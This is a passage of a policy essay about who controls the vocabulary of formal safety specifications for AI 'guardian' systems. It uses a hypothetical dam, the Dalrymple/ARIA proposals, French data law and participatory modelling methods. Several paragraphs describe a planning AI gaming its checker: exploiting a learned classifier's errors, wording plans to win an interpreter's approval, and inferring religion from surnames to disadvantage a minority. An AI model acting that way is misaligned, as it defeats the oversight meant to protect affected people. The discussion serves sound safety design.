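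Sen refused to endorse such a list. He wrote in 2004 that he had nothing against listing capabilities, but objected to "one predetermined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists" without public discussion. He thought public reasoning could change people's understanding of what matters, and that different purposes need different lists. He had himself helped create the UN's Human Development Index, which covers only health, education and income.

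Nussbaum had argued a year earlier that without a list, an appeal to freedom is too vague to guide anyone, because some freedoms are trivial and others, such as the freedom to pollute, are harmful. She also worried that people who have gone without something for a long time may not think to ask for it. She expected to revise her list, and left each country's legislature and courts to work out what the entries require.

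For a guardian system, Nussbaum is right that someone needs a list. A verifier needs something to check against before the public has finished reasoning, and an outside list can include things that nobody at a meeting thinks to mention. Sen is right about who should make the final decision, and Nussbaum's own view gives a dam's engineers no authority to interpret her entries. But someone has to turn an entry like "living in relation to nature" into a variable, such as hectares or numbers of fish. If the engineers do that alone, they regain much of the discretion that the list was supposed to remove.

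### Vetoes, exits and courts

Stakeholders who can veto the whole system can influence a vocabulary they never see. Suppose the company gains 10 from a guardian system without a wetland variable, 8 from one with it, and nothing if the fishermen veto the system. The fishermen lose 3 without the variable and gain 1 with it. The company will include the variable, because the fishermen would veto a system without it and the company would gain nothing.

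This works only if the fishermen would use the veto. If the system also brings them cheap electricity worth 5, they gain 2 without the wetland variable and 6 with it. The company can then leave the variable out, knowing that they will still accept the system. The fishermen could prevent this by committing in advance, for example by getting the council to pass a resolution that forbids it to approve any system without a wetland variable.

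Exit helps people who can take their business elsewhere. A factory owner who dislikes the priorities set for the dam may be able to buy electricity from another supplier, but the fishermen would have to leave the valley and lose most of what they want to protect.

Stakeholders often have more influence through the law. A guardian system can block a plan, but approving a plan doesn't oblige anyone to carry it out, so a court could still order the company to keep the wetland wet. The engineers would then have to change the model or ask a person to check each plan. To get such an order, the fishermen would need a law that protects this kind of wetland and enough money to sue.

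Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. This would give the fishermen a regular chance to object if each renewal included a public hearing, but they would gain nothing if renewal only meant running the verifier again against the same specification.

### Funders and governments

The designers have superiors too. Dalrymple told ARIA how it came to cancel its £18 million award. When he mentioned that he would probably select no team, the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive both quickly agreed. The award was for machine learning, but the agency could presumably stop work on the language just as fast.

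ARIA also made a design choice itself when it discouraged approaches that fit badly with probabilistic or causal modelling. It planned to judge the language researchers partly through a regular confidential survey of everyone it funds in the programme, which would ask whether others were using the language researchers' work. The survey is a reasonable test of whether the mathematics is useful, but it leaves out stakeholders such as people who live below dams.

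ARIA in turn answers to the British government, but a superior helps the stakeholders only if they can reach it more easily than they can reach the designers. Parliament created ARIA by statute in 2022 and funds it, so a villager's vote in a general election has some influence on the specification language, but only through a long chain of people with other priorities. Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so citizens cannot use that Act to demand its records.

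### Where the argument holds

The argument fails for rules and thresholds, which the villagers choose last and can easily change. If the company cannot overrule the villagers, they outrank it on how much risk it may take.

The claim that designers outrank stakeholders also fails wherever the same people choose both the vocabulary and the limits. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that formal guarantees will help rivals cooperate with little trust, as verification has done for nuclear treaties. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The category was crude, but both governments had negotiated it along with the limit, so neither outranked the other.

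The designers of the general language outrank the stakeholders, but only on a fairly narrow range of questions. They choose first, they have many reasonable options, and a single village has little hope of changing their choice. But if the language is as rich as ARIA wants, most of what it leaves out will be rules that are awkward to state or slow to check, and few villages will need them.

The domain vocabulary affects many more of the things people care about, and for it the answer depends on local institutions. The engineers outrank the fishermen in decisions about the wetland if the company controls the official version of the model, the regulator accepts the system's approval as sufficient, and no court or credible veto can stop them. If the fishermen could get a wetland variable added to the official model within a season, despite the engineers' objections and at a price they could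 afford, the engineers would not outrank them, even though the engineers had written the first version alone.

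## Keeping the vocabulary narrow on purpose, or doing without a fixed one

Gaps in the vocabulary left the wetland unprotected, but a gap can also protect people. If a guardian system has no variable for religion, nobody can order it to treat people differently because of theirs. Designers could therefore leave such categories out on purpose. Or they could do the opposite and drop the fixed vocabulary, so that villagers write their rules in ordinary language and an AI interprets them.

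### The case for leaving religion out

Suppose the dam supplies 1,000 households, 100 of which belong to a religious minority. After a power cut, the dam's AI proposes an order for reconnecting them, and the guardian system checks it. A new governor wants the minority reconnected last. He can write that rule in one line if every household's record includes its religion, but he can't write it without that variable, just as the fishermen couldn't write a rule about the wetland.

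The case for the omission starts from the possibility that someone who wants to persecute a group will control the system's rules at some point in its life. That is hard to rule out for any system meant to last for decades. It also matters more for a machine than for a human official, because a clerk who dislikes a rule can deliberately lose a file, while a guardian system would apply the rule to every household every time.

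The omission must also be hard to undo, which seems likely. The governor could simply query a list of the minority's members if one existed, but without one he would have to find out who belongs, and people could lie, refuse to answer or go to court while he tried.

Two other premises are more doubtful: that the governor has no good substitute for the missing variable, and that the minority gains more from the omission than it loses. The second is doubtful because a system that cannot identify the minority's members to harm them also cannot identify them to protect them.

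### Streets, surnames and paperwork

Suppose 90 of the 100 minority households live in one quarter, which has 120 households. A rule that reconnects this quarter last affects 90 per cent of the minority households and only 30 of the other 900 households. The governor may not care about those 30.

Real substitutes are easy to find. *Lutte contre le racisme, l’antisémitisme et la xénophobie* (2026), a report by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, notes that discrimination by origin can correlate with skin colour, surname, nationality and place of residence. When parents enrol a child in primary school, French law lets town halls ask for three documents: proof of the child's identity, of the parents' identity and of their address. Several town halls in Mayotte, a French department in the Indian Ocean, also demanded others, such as tax notices or valid residence permits. They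 didn't need to record anyone's ethnicity, but the Défenseur des droits concluded that the demands were discriminatory and shut out children of foreign origin and the poorest families.

The AI that draws up the plans may also know more than the guardian system does. It could infer religion from surnames and put the minority last even if no one had written a rule telling it to. Leaving religion out of the guardian system's vocabulary keeps it from enforcing persecution, but also from detecting persecution by the AI it checks.

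People can also use substitutes to help a group. *Race judicata* (Möschel, 2009) describes how France has given extra support to places instead of ethnic groups. In the early 1980s, France created special education zones, where many residents have an immigrant background. Sciences Po, an elite college in Paris, later let pupils from schools in these zones replace its entrance test with two papers defended before a jury. The scheme began with seven schools and had 56 by 2007. The valley's council could limit power cuts in the minority's quarter, although this would not help the ten minority households elsewhere.

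### What France chooses not to count

French law has long restricted official use of racial and ethnic categories, so France provides some evidence on whether minorities gain more than they lose from such limits. Its 1978 data protection law forbids processing data that reveal a person's alleged racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs. The law has many exceptions, including one for research and statistics.

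In 2007 members of parliament tried to let studies of discrimination record people's ethnic or racial origin with the data protection authority's permission. The Constitutional Council struck this down on procedural grounds, because it had too little to do with the immigration bill they had attached it to. The Council added that such studies may use objective data but may not rest on ethnicity or race, because that would violate Article 1 of the Constitution, which promises equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion.

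According to *Ethnic-based statistics*, a guide by the French national statistics office INSEE, objective data include a person's name, geographic origin and previous nationality. Surveys may also ask about a "feeling of belonging", but nobody may define an "ethno-racial classification" in advance or put race or religion into administrative records.

The *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025) from CNIL, the data protection authority, shows how fine these distinctions are in diversity surveys at work. An employer may ask staff where they were born and how they think others perceive them, but may not ask them to pick their ethnic group from a list. For questions about perception, CNIL prefers open answers, because a list of options might look like an ethno-racial classification. The law is thus stricter about categories that designers choose in advance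 than about words that people choose for themselves.

Möschel criticises the distinction between objective and subjective data as unclear, since the Council allows some kinds of subjective data but not others. A 2016 survey by the ombudsman asked people how others saw them and did offer a list, including "white", "black" and "Arab".

The fear behind these rules is well founded. During the Second World War, the Vichy regime classified French citizens by race, which made it easier to deport French Jews to concentration camps. LDH (2026), the French human rights league, describes a recent cause for worry. In late 2024, a far-right town hall asked INSEE how many people of foreign origin, including those whose parents were foreign, lived in its housing. The census did not yet collect this information.

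Since 2025 the French census has included an optional question about where people's parents were born, which the ombudsman had recommended as a way to fight discrimination, according to Droits & Libertés' *Recensement 2025 un changement qui divise* (2025). LDH and several trade unions urge people not to answer it. They argue that categories in the census spread to every other file, since ministries' statisticians can link census data to records on schools, justice and employment.

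CNIL, the data protection authority, had approved the question in its *Délibération n° 2023-133 du 7 décembre 2023* (2023). INSEE had told CNIL that people could use the answers to approximate ethnic origin, and planned to publish detailed figures only for fairly large areas, such as towns of more than 5,000 people. That limit would make it harder to identify a particular family, but the mayor of such a town could still see the total.

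### What France loses by not counting

Police in France carried out about 47 million identity checks in 2021, according to the national audit office. The Défenseur des droits reports that discrimination is hard to prove in court because these checks are not properly recorded. A man subjected to a discriminatory check won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in June 2025, thirteen years after it began.

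The ombudsman surveyed 5,030 people between October 2024 and January 2025 to find out whom the police stop. Young men perceived as black, Arab or North African were four times as likely as the rest of the population to have been checked. They were twelve times as likely to have faced a more intrusive check, such as a search or a trip to the police station.

Researchers don't need an official register of ethnicity to show that discrimination exists. The main obstacle in court is that France keeps no record of the checks themselves, though it could do so without any ethnic category. However, a survey of this size cannot show which police stations are the worst. INSEE made a similar argument for the census question on parents' birthplace, saying that occasional surveys are expensive and don't cover small areas. When it tested the question on nearly 1,200 people, only 4 to 5 per cent found it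 too personal. About 80 per cent of people answered it in the 2025 census, according to The Connexion's *French census criticised for question on parental birthplace*.

LDH replies that surveys already show how large the problem is, and that France now needs effective policies more than data. It adds that nobody has named a policy that needs the new figures. This is a fair challenge, but a council could at least use local figures to see whether its own schools or housing office had a problem.

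Restrictions can also make people more cautious than the law requires. Santé publique France's *Le rôle de l’origine migratoire comme déterminant social de la santé* (2026) reports that French research on health inequalities rarely considers migration, partly because researchers don't know what the law allows. Yet such research can correct a prejudice. HIV reporting forms have recorded patients' origins for over twenty years, partly because officials feared that immigrants were bringing HIV into France. A later survey found that nearly half of infected immigrants had caught it after they arrived, because of their living conditions in the first years.

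One method measures discrimination without recording anyone's origin. Researchers send out pairs of applications, for jobs for example, that are identical except for the name. An auditor could do the same at the dam by giving the AI two lists of households that differ only in their surnames and comparing the orders it proposes. This would catch an AI that reacts to surnames, but not one that neglects the minority's whole quarter.

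The French rules also suggest a compromise in which religion is kept out of the guardian system and someone else asks about it. For workplace surveys, CNIL recommends that an outside body collect voluntary answers and give the employer only totals, and it forbids using the answers for decisions about individuals. In the valley, an independent statistician could survey households after each winter and publish how long the minority had gone without power. The guardian system still couldn't prevent an unfair order, but the villagers would find out about it.

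With that safeguard, there is a good case for leaving religion or political opinion out of the vocabulary. That case does not extend to the wetland, since it is hard to see how a governor could use a count of hectares to persecute anyone.

### Rules in ordinary language

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context). The dam's rules about floods and drownings are at level 3, which covers handwritten formal rules for a few properties. At level 2, people write the specification in natural language and a black-box AI interprets it.

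At level 2 the villagers could write "Don't spoil the August gatherings at the wetland" without waiting for an engineer to define a gathering. The formal limits on what a specification language can state would no longer stop them. The interpreter would still need more information than the model's four numbers, so the villagers would also have to give it photographs, maps or reports from the fishermen.

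AI companies already use long documents in ordinary language to shape their models. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, with the company's rules above those of developers and users, and illustrates its principles with sample conversations. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains reasons and leaves the model to use its judgment. These documents guide the AI that acts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, are closer to a guardian system. They classify content according to a written policy that a developer provides and can change without retraining the model.

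This flexibility rules out proof. No verifier can prove that a plan won't spoil a gathering, because the rule has no formal meaning. Engineers could run the interpreter on 1,000 simulated summers and report that it objected to only two, but this would be evidence about the interpreter's verdicts, not about the gatherings. The AI that draws up the plans could also word them to win the interpreter's approval, a tactic that would not work on a proof checker.

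*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that utility functions and preference rankings represent values poorly, and that unstructured text does too, because it doesn't separate a lasting value from a slogan or a passing wish. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which fall between formulas and free text. They have enough structure to make such distinctions and to represent how people's values depend on their relationships and institutions. In a related project from 2024, Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe and Oliver Klingefjord recorded a value as a list of what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. Edelman and Lowe, who co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, lead the ARIA project on formal models of society.

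For the families who meet at the wetland, such a list might include whether neighbours help each other and whether old quarrels get settled. A system could then treat the gatherings as part of how they want to live, instead of trading them off against a wish for more air conditioning on a hot day. This would capture much of what a count of hectares leaves out. But someone still has to decide what counts as a lasting value, and a villager with a bedridden mother might reasonably object if her wish for air conditioning were not counted as one.

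### Predicates learned from examples

Level 4 keeps the formal logic but lets neural networks define some of its terms, such as "healthy". If the villagers required the wetland to be healthy at every hour of the thirty days, the verifier would handle "at every hour" exactly, but a proof would establish only that the network would label the wetland "healthy" throughout.

For such a proof, the world model must predict the network's inputs. If the network evaluates photographs, the model must predict photographs of the wetland weeks ahead, which is far harder than predicting a water level. The engineers could make the proof easier by training the network on water levels and oxygen readings instead. But then they would again have to choose a fixed list of variables, and the network could only combine the variables on that list.

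The network will also make mistakes, and an AI that searches for the best plan may find them. If the network passes 1 per cent of the plans that would kill the wetland, and the AI considers 1,000 such plans, about ten will pass. If those ten produce more electricity than any harmless plan, the AI will submit one of them, so the network could fail the first time it mattered. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable against a strong optimiser.

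More data may not settle what a term means. If every photograph of a healthy wetland shows both water and birds, the labels fit "has water" and "has birds" equally well. Dalrymple and colleagues report a similar ambiguity in reward learning, where most sources of data cannot identify a single reward function even in unlimited amounts. Photographs of a flooded wetland without birds would settle this case, but someone has to think of taking them.

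### Translating a policy into variables

Another approach is to let people write in ordinary language and have software translate it into fixed variables. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a tool that does this, described in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the tool extracts variables and formal rules from it. One rule might be that full-time employees with more than twelve months' service can take parental leave.

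Suppose an employee tells the company's chatbot that she works full-time and has been there for eighteen months, and the chatbot replies that she can take leave. Several language models translate this exchange into values for the variables, and a logic solver checks the answer against the rules. AWS says the solver's check is mathematically sound if the translation is correct, but warns that the translation may contain errors. If too few of the models agree on a translation, the tool reports an ambiguity.

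The check covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the tool may return "valid". It will probably also list the fake note as untranslated, which users should treat as a warning.

A similar tool at the dam might approve a plan whose description mentioned drying out the wetland, but it would probably flag those words as untranslated. That would be an improvement, because the omission would be visible. The warning would help only if someone read it and could stop the plan. A guardian system could block every plan with untranslated words, but it would then block many harmless ones, so a person would have to sort through the warnings.

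The tool also scores how much of the source document its rules cover, and links each rule to the statements behind it. This gives an auditor the outside list she needs to find an omission. The score should fall if the rules left out a wetland that the villagers' charter mentioned, but it could still be perfect if the charter never mentioned the wetland.

AWS generally advises users to keep the vocabulary small by deleting variables that no rule uses, and by reducing the number of variables if a check becomes too complex. It also calls the plain-language description of each variable the most important factor in accurate translation. For length of service, for example, a good description includes an instruction for the models to convert years into months. If the description of a wetland variable instructed them to record "wet" whenever any water was visible, it would undo most of a careful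 rule.

### Who decides what a word means

When the engineers defined "wet" as at least thirty hectares under water, the fishermen could read the definition and dispute it. If the rule is "keep the wetland healthy", there may be no number to dispute. The boundary between healthy and unhealthy depends on how a company trained the interpreter. It can move when the company releases a new version, so a plan that passed in May might fail in June even though the rule's wording hasn't changed.

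Different interpreters can also disagree about the same text. In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues had three leading models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the models agreed only moderately. Judges disagree too, but they publish their reasons, and other courts can overrule their decisions. An AI can also give reasons, but they may not be what produced its verdict.

In its constitution, Anthropic openly asks Claude to interpret unclear passages in the way that makes the document most coherent, in light of Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. That is sensible for a company's own model. If the villagers used a similar interpreter for their charter, they would want it to consider their intentions instead, and they would depend on the developer to train it to do so.

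The villagers can take back some of this power. They could add examples to the rule, such as photographs of the wetland in good and bad years, and keep the same version of the interpreter until they had tested the next one. They could also require approval from several interpreters made by different companies, though models that learned from similar data may share the same mistakes. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-safeguard models, so a village with enough money and expertise could retrain one. Without such measures, the developer would have more influence than the villagers over what their rule meant, whatever rule they wrote.

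An interpreter that understands "keep the wetland healthy" also understands "reconnect the minority last", so the governor could now write the rule that a narrow vocabulary would have prevented. Whether the interpreter enforced it would depend on its training. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. An interpreter trained in this way might protect the minority better than leaving a variable out of the vocabulary would, because it could also recognise the rule about their quarter as disguised persecution. But the minority would then depend on a company that could change the training, and that most of them had never dealt with.

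## Ways to open the choice of representation to challenge

Whoever designs the vocabulary or trains the interpreter will sometimes make mistakes, and the villagers need a way to make them reconsider. The villagers could draw the model themselves, keep a rival model and translate between the two, request new variables, test the model with pairs of cases, or object in ordinary words to someone who can stop the dam's AI. The table shows how each option might work at the dam.

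| Device | Layer it reaches | Who can start it | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the model together | Domain vocabulary | Whoever calls the meetings | The group, within the tool's format | Time and a trained facilitator |
| Rival models with translations | Domain vocabulary, if the general language can host both models | Anyone who can build a model | The regulator, who says which models count | Larger proofs |
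| Requests for variables | Domain vocabulary, occasionally the general language | Anyone affected | The model's maintainers, subject to appeal | Answering requests and measuring new things |
| Pairs of cases | Domain vocabulary and some gaps in the general language | Anyone with two cases | The test finds the gap, but the company decides whether to fix it | Collecting cases |
| Objections and a power to halt | None directly, but it can make up for gaps in any layer | Anyone affected | A person or panel | Lost electricity and false alarms |

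### Drawing the model together

System dynamics is a way of modelling feedback in which people draw what affects what before they write any equations. In the community-based version, the people who live with a problem make the drawings. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposed using it when a company decides what its machine-learning system should predict. Product managers, analysts and engineers usually make that decision, and they often know little about the lives of the people it affects most.

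A session at the dam could begin with a causal loop diagram. A plus sign on an arrow means two quantities rise and fall together, other things being equal, and a minus sign means one falls when the other rises. The fishermen might draw a plus from water in the old river bed to the size of the wetland, and another from the wetland to the number of fish. More fish mean a bigger catch, but a bigger catch leaves fewer fish, so those two arrows form a loop that limits the number of fish. Someone else might link the wetland to the August gatherings, and the gatherings to the settling of quarrels. Families who had never connected their quarrels with the water might then see the link.

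The group could then turn this sketch into a stock and flow diagram, which a computer can simulate. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, and flows fill or drain it. If *W* is the water in the wetland on day *t*, then

$$W_{t+1}=W_t+\text{inflow}_t-\text{loss}_t.$$

Suppose the wetland holds 100 units of water, loses 5 a day and gets 5 a day from the old bed. If the company sends all the water through the bypass and the losses continue at the same rate, the wetland will be dry in 20 days, before a thirty-day plan ends. The villagers now have a variable and a rule for how it changes, which is most of what the guardian system needs.

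These diagrams also show what a model leaves out. A flow that leaves the model ends in a cloud symbol, and whatever enters the cloud has no further effect in the model. The engineers' diagram might show the released water running past the lower village into a cloud. A fisherman who can't read a formula could point to the cloud and say that the model leaves out the water where he fishes.

Martin and colleagues cite projects that used the method for maternal and child health, food supply, mental health and alcohol abuse. These projects are some evidence that communities can build such models. Martin and colleagues did not test the method on a machine-learning system, so there is less reason to be confident that it would change what engineers build. One of the method's aims is to teach people to make models without outside help, which would be useful to a village that needs to revise its model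 in five years.

The villagers would still be using a general language that someone else had chosen. A stock has to be a quantity that accumulates, so the language can represent water more easily than the sanctity of a burial ground. Integrated Modelling's *Participatory modelling* describes software that groups use to draw concept maps, but the software enforces correct links between the concepts according to an "adopted worldview".

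The same limit applies to CatColab, a modelling tool that several people can edit at once. Topos Institute's *CatColab* page says that anyone, "from citizen to scientist", should be able to contribute in a language they find comfortable. But to do anything except write text, users must first choose a logic, which determines what kinds of statement their model can contain. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) described the tool as early alpha in May. ARIA funds a project at Topos Research UK on the kind of mathematics behind CatColab, so a guardian system might one day be able to use a model that villagers drew.

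### How much say participants usually get

Participants in a modelling session may find that the engineers have already made the important decisions. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. None let participants decide against using AI. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects kept community members involved throughout. One researcher interviewed for the paper admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, and most of those interviewed wanted to do more but lacked time and money.

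Companies seem to involve the public even less. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI. Of these, 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public in its development. Thirty-two per cent said it affected people who were not users, and 11 per cent had involved them. Developers, senior executives and company lawyers were most likely to decide whom to involve. Most respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry, but gaps this large are unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

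*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Of the 131 participatory AI projects in its atlas, 85 involved people in formulating the problem and 72 in governance. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so the atlas can't show how common such influence is. Even among these projects, only 16 involved people in training the model and nine in developing it.

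*The Right to AI* (2025) reports that early engagement can reveal cultural or ethical problems before they become entrenched, and that later consultation often feels tokenistic. The dam company should therefore involve the fishermen before it buys its sensors. If it waits until the model is finished, the fishermen may be able to decide only minor details, such as the colour of the flood warnings.

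### Translating between two models

The company and the fishermen could also each keep their own model. *A Category Theory Approach to Interoperability* (2020) explains that having systems work together through agreed structures and open standards can limit the dominance of any one system. ARIA's meta-ontology is meant to host many modelling languages, so it could presumably hold both models. Whether this helps the fishermen depends on how their rules are translated.

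Some translations lose nothing. Suppose the fishermen measure the reservoir's water level by marks on a flooded church tower, and the seventh mark is at 94 metres. "Never above the seventh mark" and "never above 94 metres" permit the same courses of events, so either side can use the other's rule.

Now suppose the fishermen's model records the water that goes down the old bed, *b*, and through the bypass, *c*, while the company's model records only the total release, *r*. The translation from the fishermen's states to the company's is

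$$t(b,c)=b+c=r.$$

If the company has a rule that *r* must not exceed 100, the fishermen can write it as *b* + *c* ≤ 100, which always gives the same verdict. But the company can't translate the fishermen's rule that *b* must be at least 20, because a total of 60 could mean that all the water went down the old bed or that none did.

The company could try two approximations. A strict version would approve a total only if every way of dividing it between the channels satisfied the fishermen's rule. This would block every plan, because the bypass could always take everything. A lenient version would approve a total if at least one way of dividing it satisfied the rule. That reduces the rule to *r* ≥ 20, which would allow a plan that sends 60 units through the bypass. A rule can thus be translated into a coarser vocabulary only if it doesn't depend on distinctions that the coarser vocabulary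 drops. To enforce the fishermen's rule, the guardian system has to check it in their model.

It could do so in a combined model, where each state pairs a state from one model with a state from the other that has the same total release. If each model has 1,000 states, spread evenly over ten levels of release, the combined model has 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 states. That is a hundred times as many as either model alone, but a tenth of the million there would be if the two models had no quantity in common.

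*Category Theory and Model-Driven Engineering* (2012) argues that when models describe overlapping parts of the world, their builders need to specify the relations between them precisely and in a way that respects each model's structure. At the dam this means that the translation must also fit how the river changes over time:

$$t(\text{next}_F(s))=\text{next}_C(t(s))$$

Here *s* is a state of the fishermen's model, and the two "next" functions give the fishermen's and the company's predictions for an hour later. Translating the fishermen's prediction into the company's model should give the same answer as translating *s* and then applying the company's prediction. If the company's model allows several possible outcomes, they should include the fishermen's translated prediction.

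This condition can give the fishermen a strong argument. Suppose both models also record the water level at the lower village, and the fishermen's model correctly shows that the wetland soaks up floodwater. After a storm, the level then depends on how much water went down the old bed, which the company's model ignores. The two sides of the equation are therefore unequal, and the fishermen can show that the company's model is wrong about flood risk, which the company already cares about, without having to persuade anyone to care about fish.

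If a plan passes in one model and fails in the other, someone has to decide which result counts. The regulator could require plans to pass in both, but then anyone could block all releases from the dam by submitting a model in which every release causes a flood. The regulator would therefore need a test for admitting models, such as whether they can predict last year's gauge readings. The fishermen would also have to pay a modeller, which a well-funded environmental group could do more easily.

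### Asking for a new variable

Requests take fewer resources. The villagers could send the company a description of what the model lacks, and the company would have a duty to answer.

Wikidata, a free volunteer-run database, has had a request system for years, though without such a duty. Its data support Wikipedia, Google's search engine and Amazon's voice assistant. It describes more than 100 million things using about 10,000 properties, such as date of birth. Anyone can add a fact under an existing property, but a new property requires a public discussion. The proposer gives reasons and examples, and other editors vote for or against. If they agree, an administrator or a property creator (an editor with special rights) adds it.

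*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) covers these discussions up to November 2021, by which time 3,058 editors had taken part in 10,009 discussions of property proposals. A typical proposal attracted about five people, and two or three votes were often enough for a decision. Deleting a property took much longer than creating one. Koutsiana and colleagues also closely read 69 discussions about properties and policies and judged 21 controversial. Of those, 13 ended without consensus, sometimes because an administrator closed them after months of silence.

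Wikidata shows that a large community can keep extending a shared vocabulary and stay mostly polite. But the people who take part are unusually committed. *Talking Wikidata*, by Koutsiana, Reklos and colleagues, cites a finding that 0.08 per cent of editors made 80 per cent of all edits. Many people who hear an answer from a voice assistant have probably never heard of Wikidata, let alone voted on its properties. The arguments also favour insiders, since editors often appeal to policies and earlier cases that a newcomer won't know. In the controversial discussions, a quarter of the participants made a reasonable point in a post or two and then left.

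The dam would need firmer rules. The company could have 60 days to answer each request in writing, and if it refused, the villagers could appeal to the regulator. Silence should count as acceptance, or at least trigger an automatic appeal, because otherwise the company could block a request by not replying. An adviser could help fishermen turn a complaint like "the water is wrong" into a usable request.

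A new variable also costs more at the dam than on Wikidata, where a property can stay empty for years without much harm. The company may therefore have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests, but it should have to state them. The regulator could also ask it to pay for new gauges when the villagers can't afford them.

Most requests would concern the domain vocabulary. If the villagers asked for a rule that compares two risks and the general language couldn't express it, the company would have to pass the request to the language's maintainers. They might serve hundreds of dams and have little reason to hurry, so the duty to answer should apply to them too.

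### Pairs of cases

To make a request, a person has to know what is missing. A simple test can help with this, because a model that gives two cases the same record can't support any rule that treats them differently. An auditor collects pairs of cases in ordinary words or photographs, asks the villagers whether the difference matters, and compares the model's records. At the dam, the results might look like this:

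| Pair of cases | Difference matters to villagers? | Records differ? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same release through the old bed or the bypass | Yes | No | Gap |
| A large release with or without a warning siren, with nobody hurt | Yes | No | Gap |
| A power cut at noon or at midnight | Yes | Yes | No gap |
| The same output from the left or right turbine | No | No | Harmless merging |
| Reservoir at 94.1 or 94.2 metres | No | Yes | Unneeded detail |

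The test found the wetland problem and also showed that the model doesn't record whether people get a warning, which nobody had mentioned. The villagers can now ask for two variables to be added and attach the evidence.

Martin and colleagues describe a case in which such a test could have helped. Tools in American health care were meant to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. The developers used past spending as a stand-in for need, but Black patients had often spent less because they had less access to care. The tools therefore tended to overlook them, even when their illnesses were complex. Martin and colleagues think that involving Black patients in formulating the problem would probably have prevented this. A simpler step would have been to show doctors two patients with the same past costs, one mildly ill and the other seriously ill but unable to get appointments. If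 the doctors had judged that the two needed different help, the developers would have known that spending was a poor stand-in.

Testing random pairs is inefficient. If one pair in a hundred would expose a particular gap, an auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A fisherman who has noticed the gap can supply the right pair immediately. For gaps that nobody has noticed, the auditor could pick pairs of past days on which the model's four numbers were nearly the same and ask the villagers how the days differed. Someone might remember, for example, that the wetland stank on one of them.

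The villagers won't always agree on which differences matter. The auditor could count a pair even if only a few people see a difference, because adding a variable allows a rule that uses it but doesn't require one. But the test will also turn up gaps that the designers left on purpose, such as a missing variable for religion, and those gaps should stay.

Pairs can also expose some limits of the general language. The river that people can restore and the one whose bed someone has filled with concrete are enough to show that LTL cannot state the villagers' rule about restoration. But no single pair would show that PCTL cannot require equal risks. For any fair plan and any unfair plan, some threshold separates them, so the problem appears only when one rule has to work for every plan.

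### Objecting in ordinary words

The remaining device works outside the formal system. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what makes an AI system safe. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options matter about equally but differ in kind, so neither is better and no common scale can measure them. Choosing between cheap electricity and the August gatherings could be a hard choice.

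Dobbe and colleagues trace many disputes about safety to vagueness, as in the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Some designers assume there is a correct answer, which a machine could learn by observing what people prefer. Others think no scheme can capture every human value, so people must be free to refuse a system altogether. Still others think communities give words their meaning, and try to make outcomes fair across groups. Dobbe and colleagues say each approach relies on one kind of feedback and neglects the rest.

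Dobbe and colleagues identify two dangers in choosing a model's features. An "underfeaturized" model leaves out something people might want to debate, as the dam's model leaves out the wetland. A "misfeaturized" model includes features in an unsuitable form, such as a variable that calls the wetland "wet" if any water stands in it. Adding a missing feature can therefore replace the first problem with the second, and they want stakeholders to be able to challenge both.

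They call this kind of challenge dissent. A villager who asks for a lower limit on drownings gives feedback that the guardian system can already use, but if she says that the company is measuring the wrong things, she is dissenting, because she questions the basis of the specification. A company that collects feedback only through ratings of the existing rules will never hear this dissent.

Dobbe and colleagues also ask whether people can withdraw from the system (exit) and whether they can propose changes and find out what happened to their proposals (voice). The fishermen can't easily leave the valley, so they depend on voice. If consensus fails and dissent persists during a system's design, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building it.

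The paper offers a framework but does not test its proposals or describe how a power to halt would work. At the dam, the council could appoint a small panel with the power to suspend an approved plan. The company would publish each plan before it takes effect, and any resident could bring an objection to the panel in ordinary language. The panel would have to give its reasons and review every suspension within a few days.

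The panel also has to decide what happens during a suspension. Switching to the backup controller could dry out the wetland just as the suspended plan would have, if the engineers designed that controller with the same four variables. The panel could require the company to follow last year's releases instead, after checking that they would be safe for both villages under current conditions.

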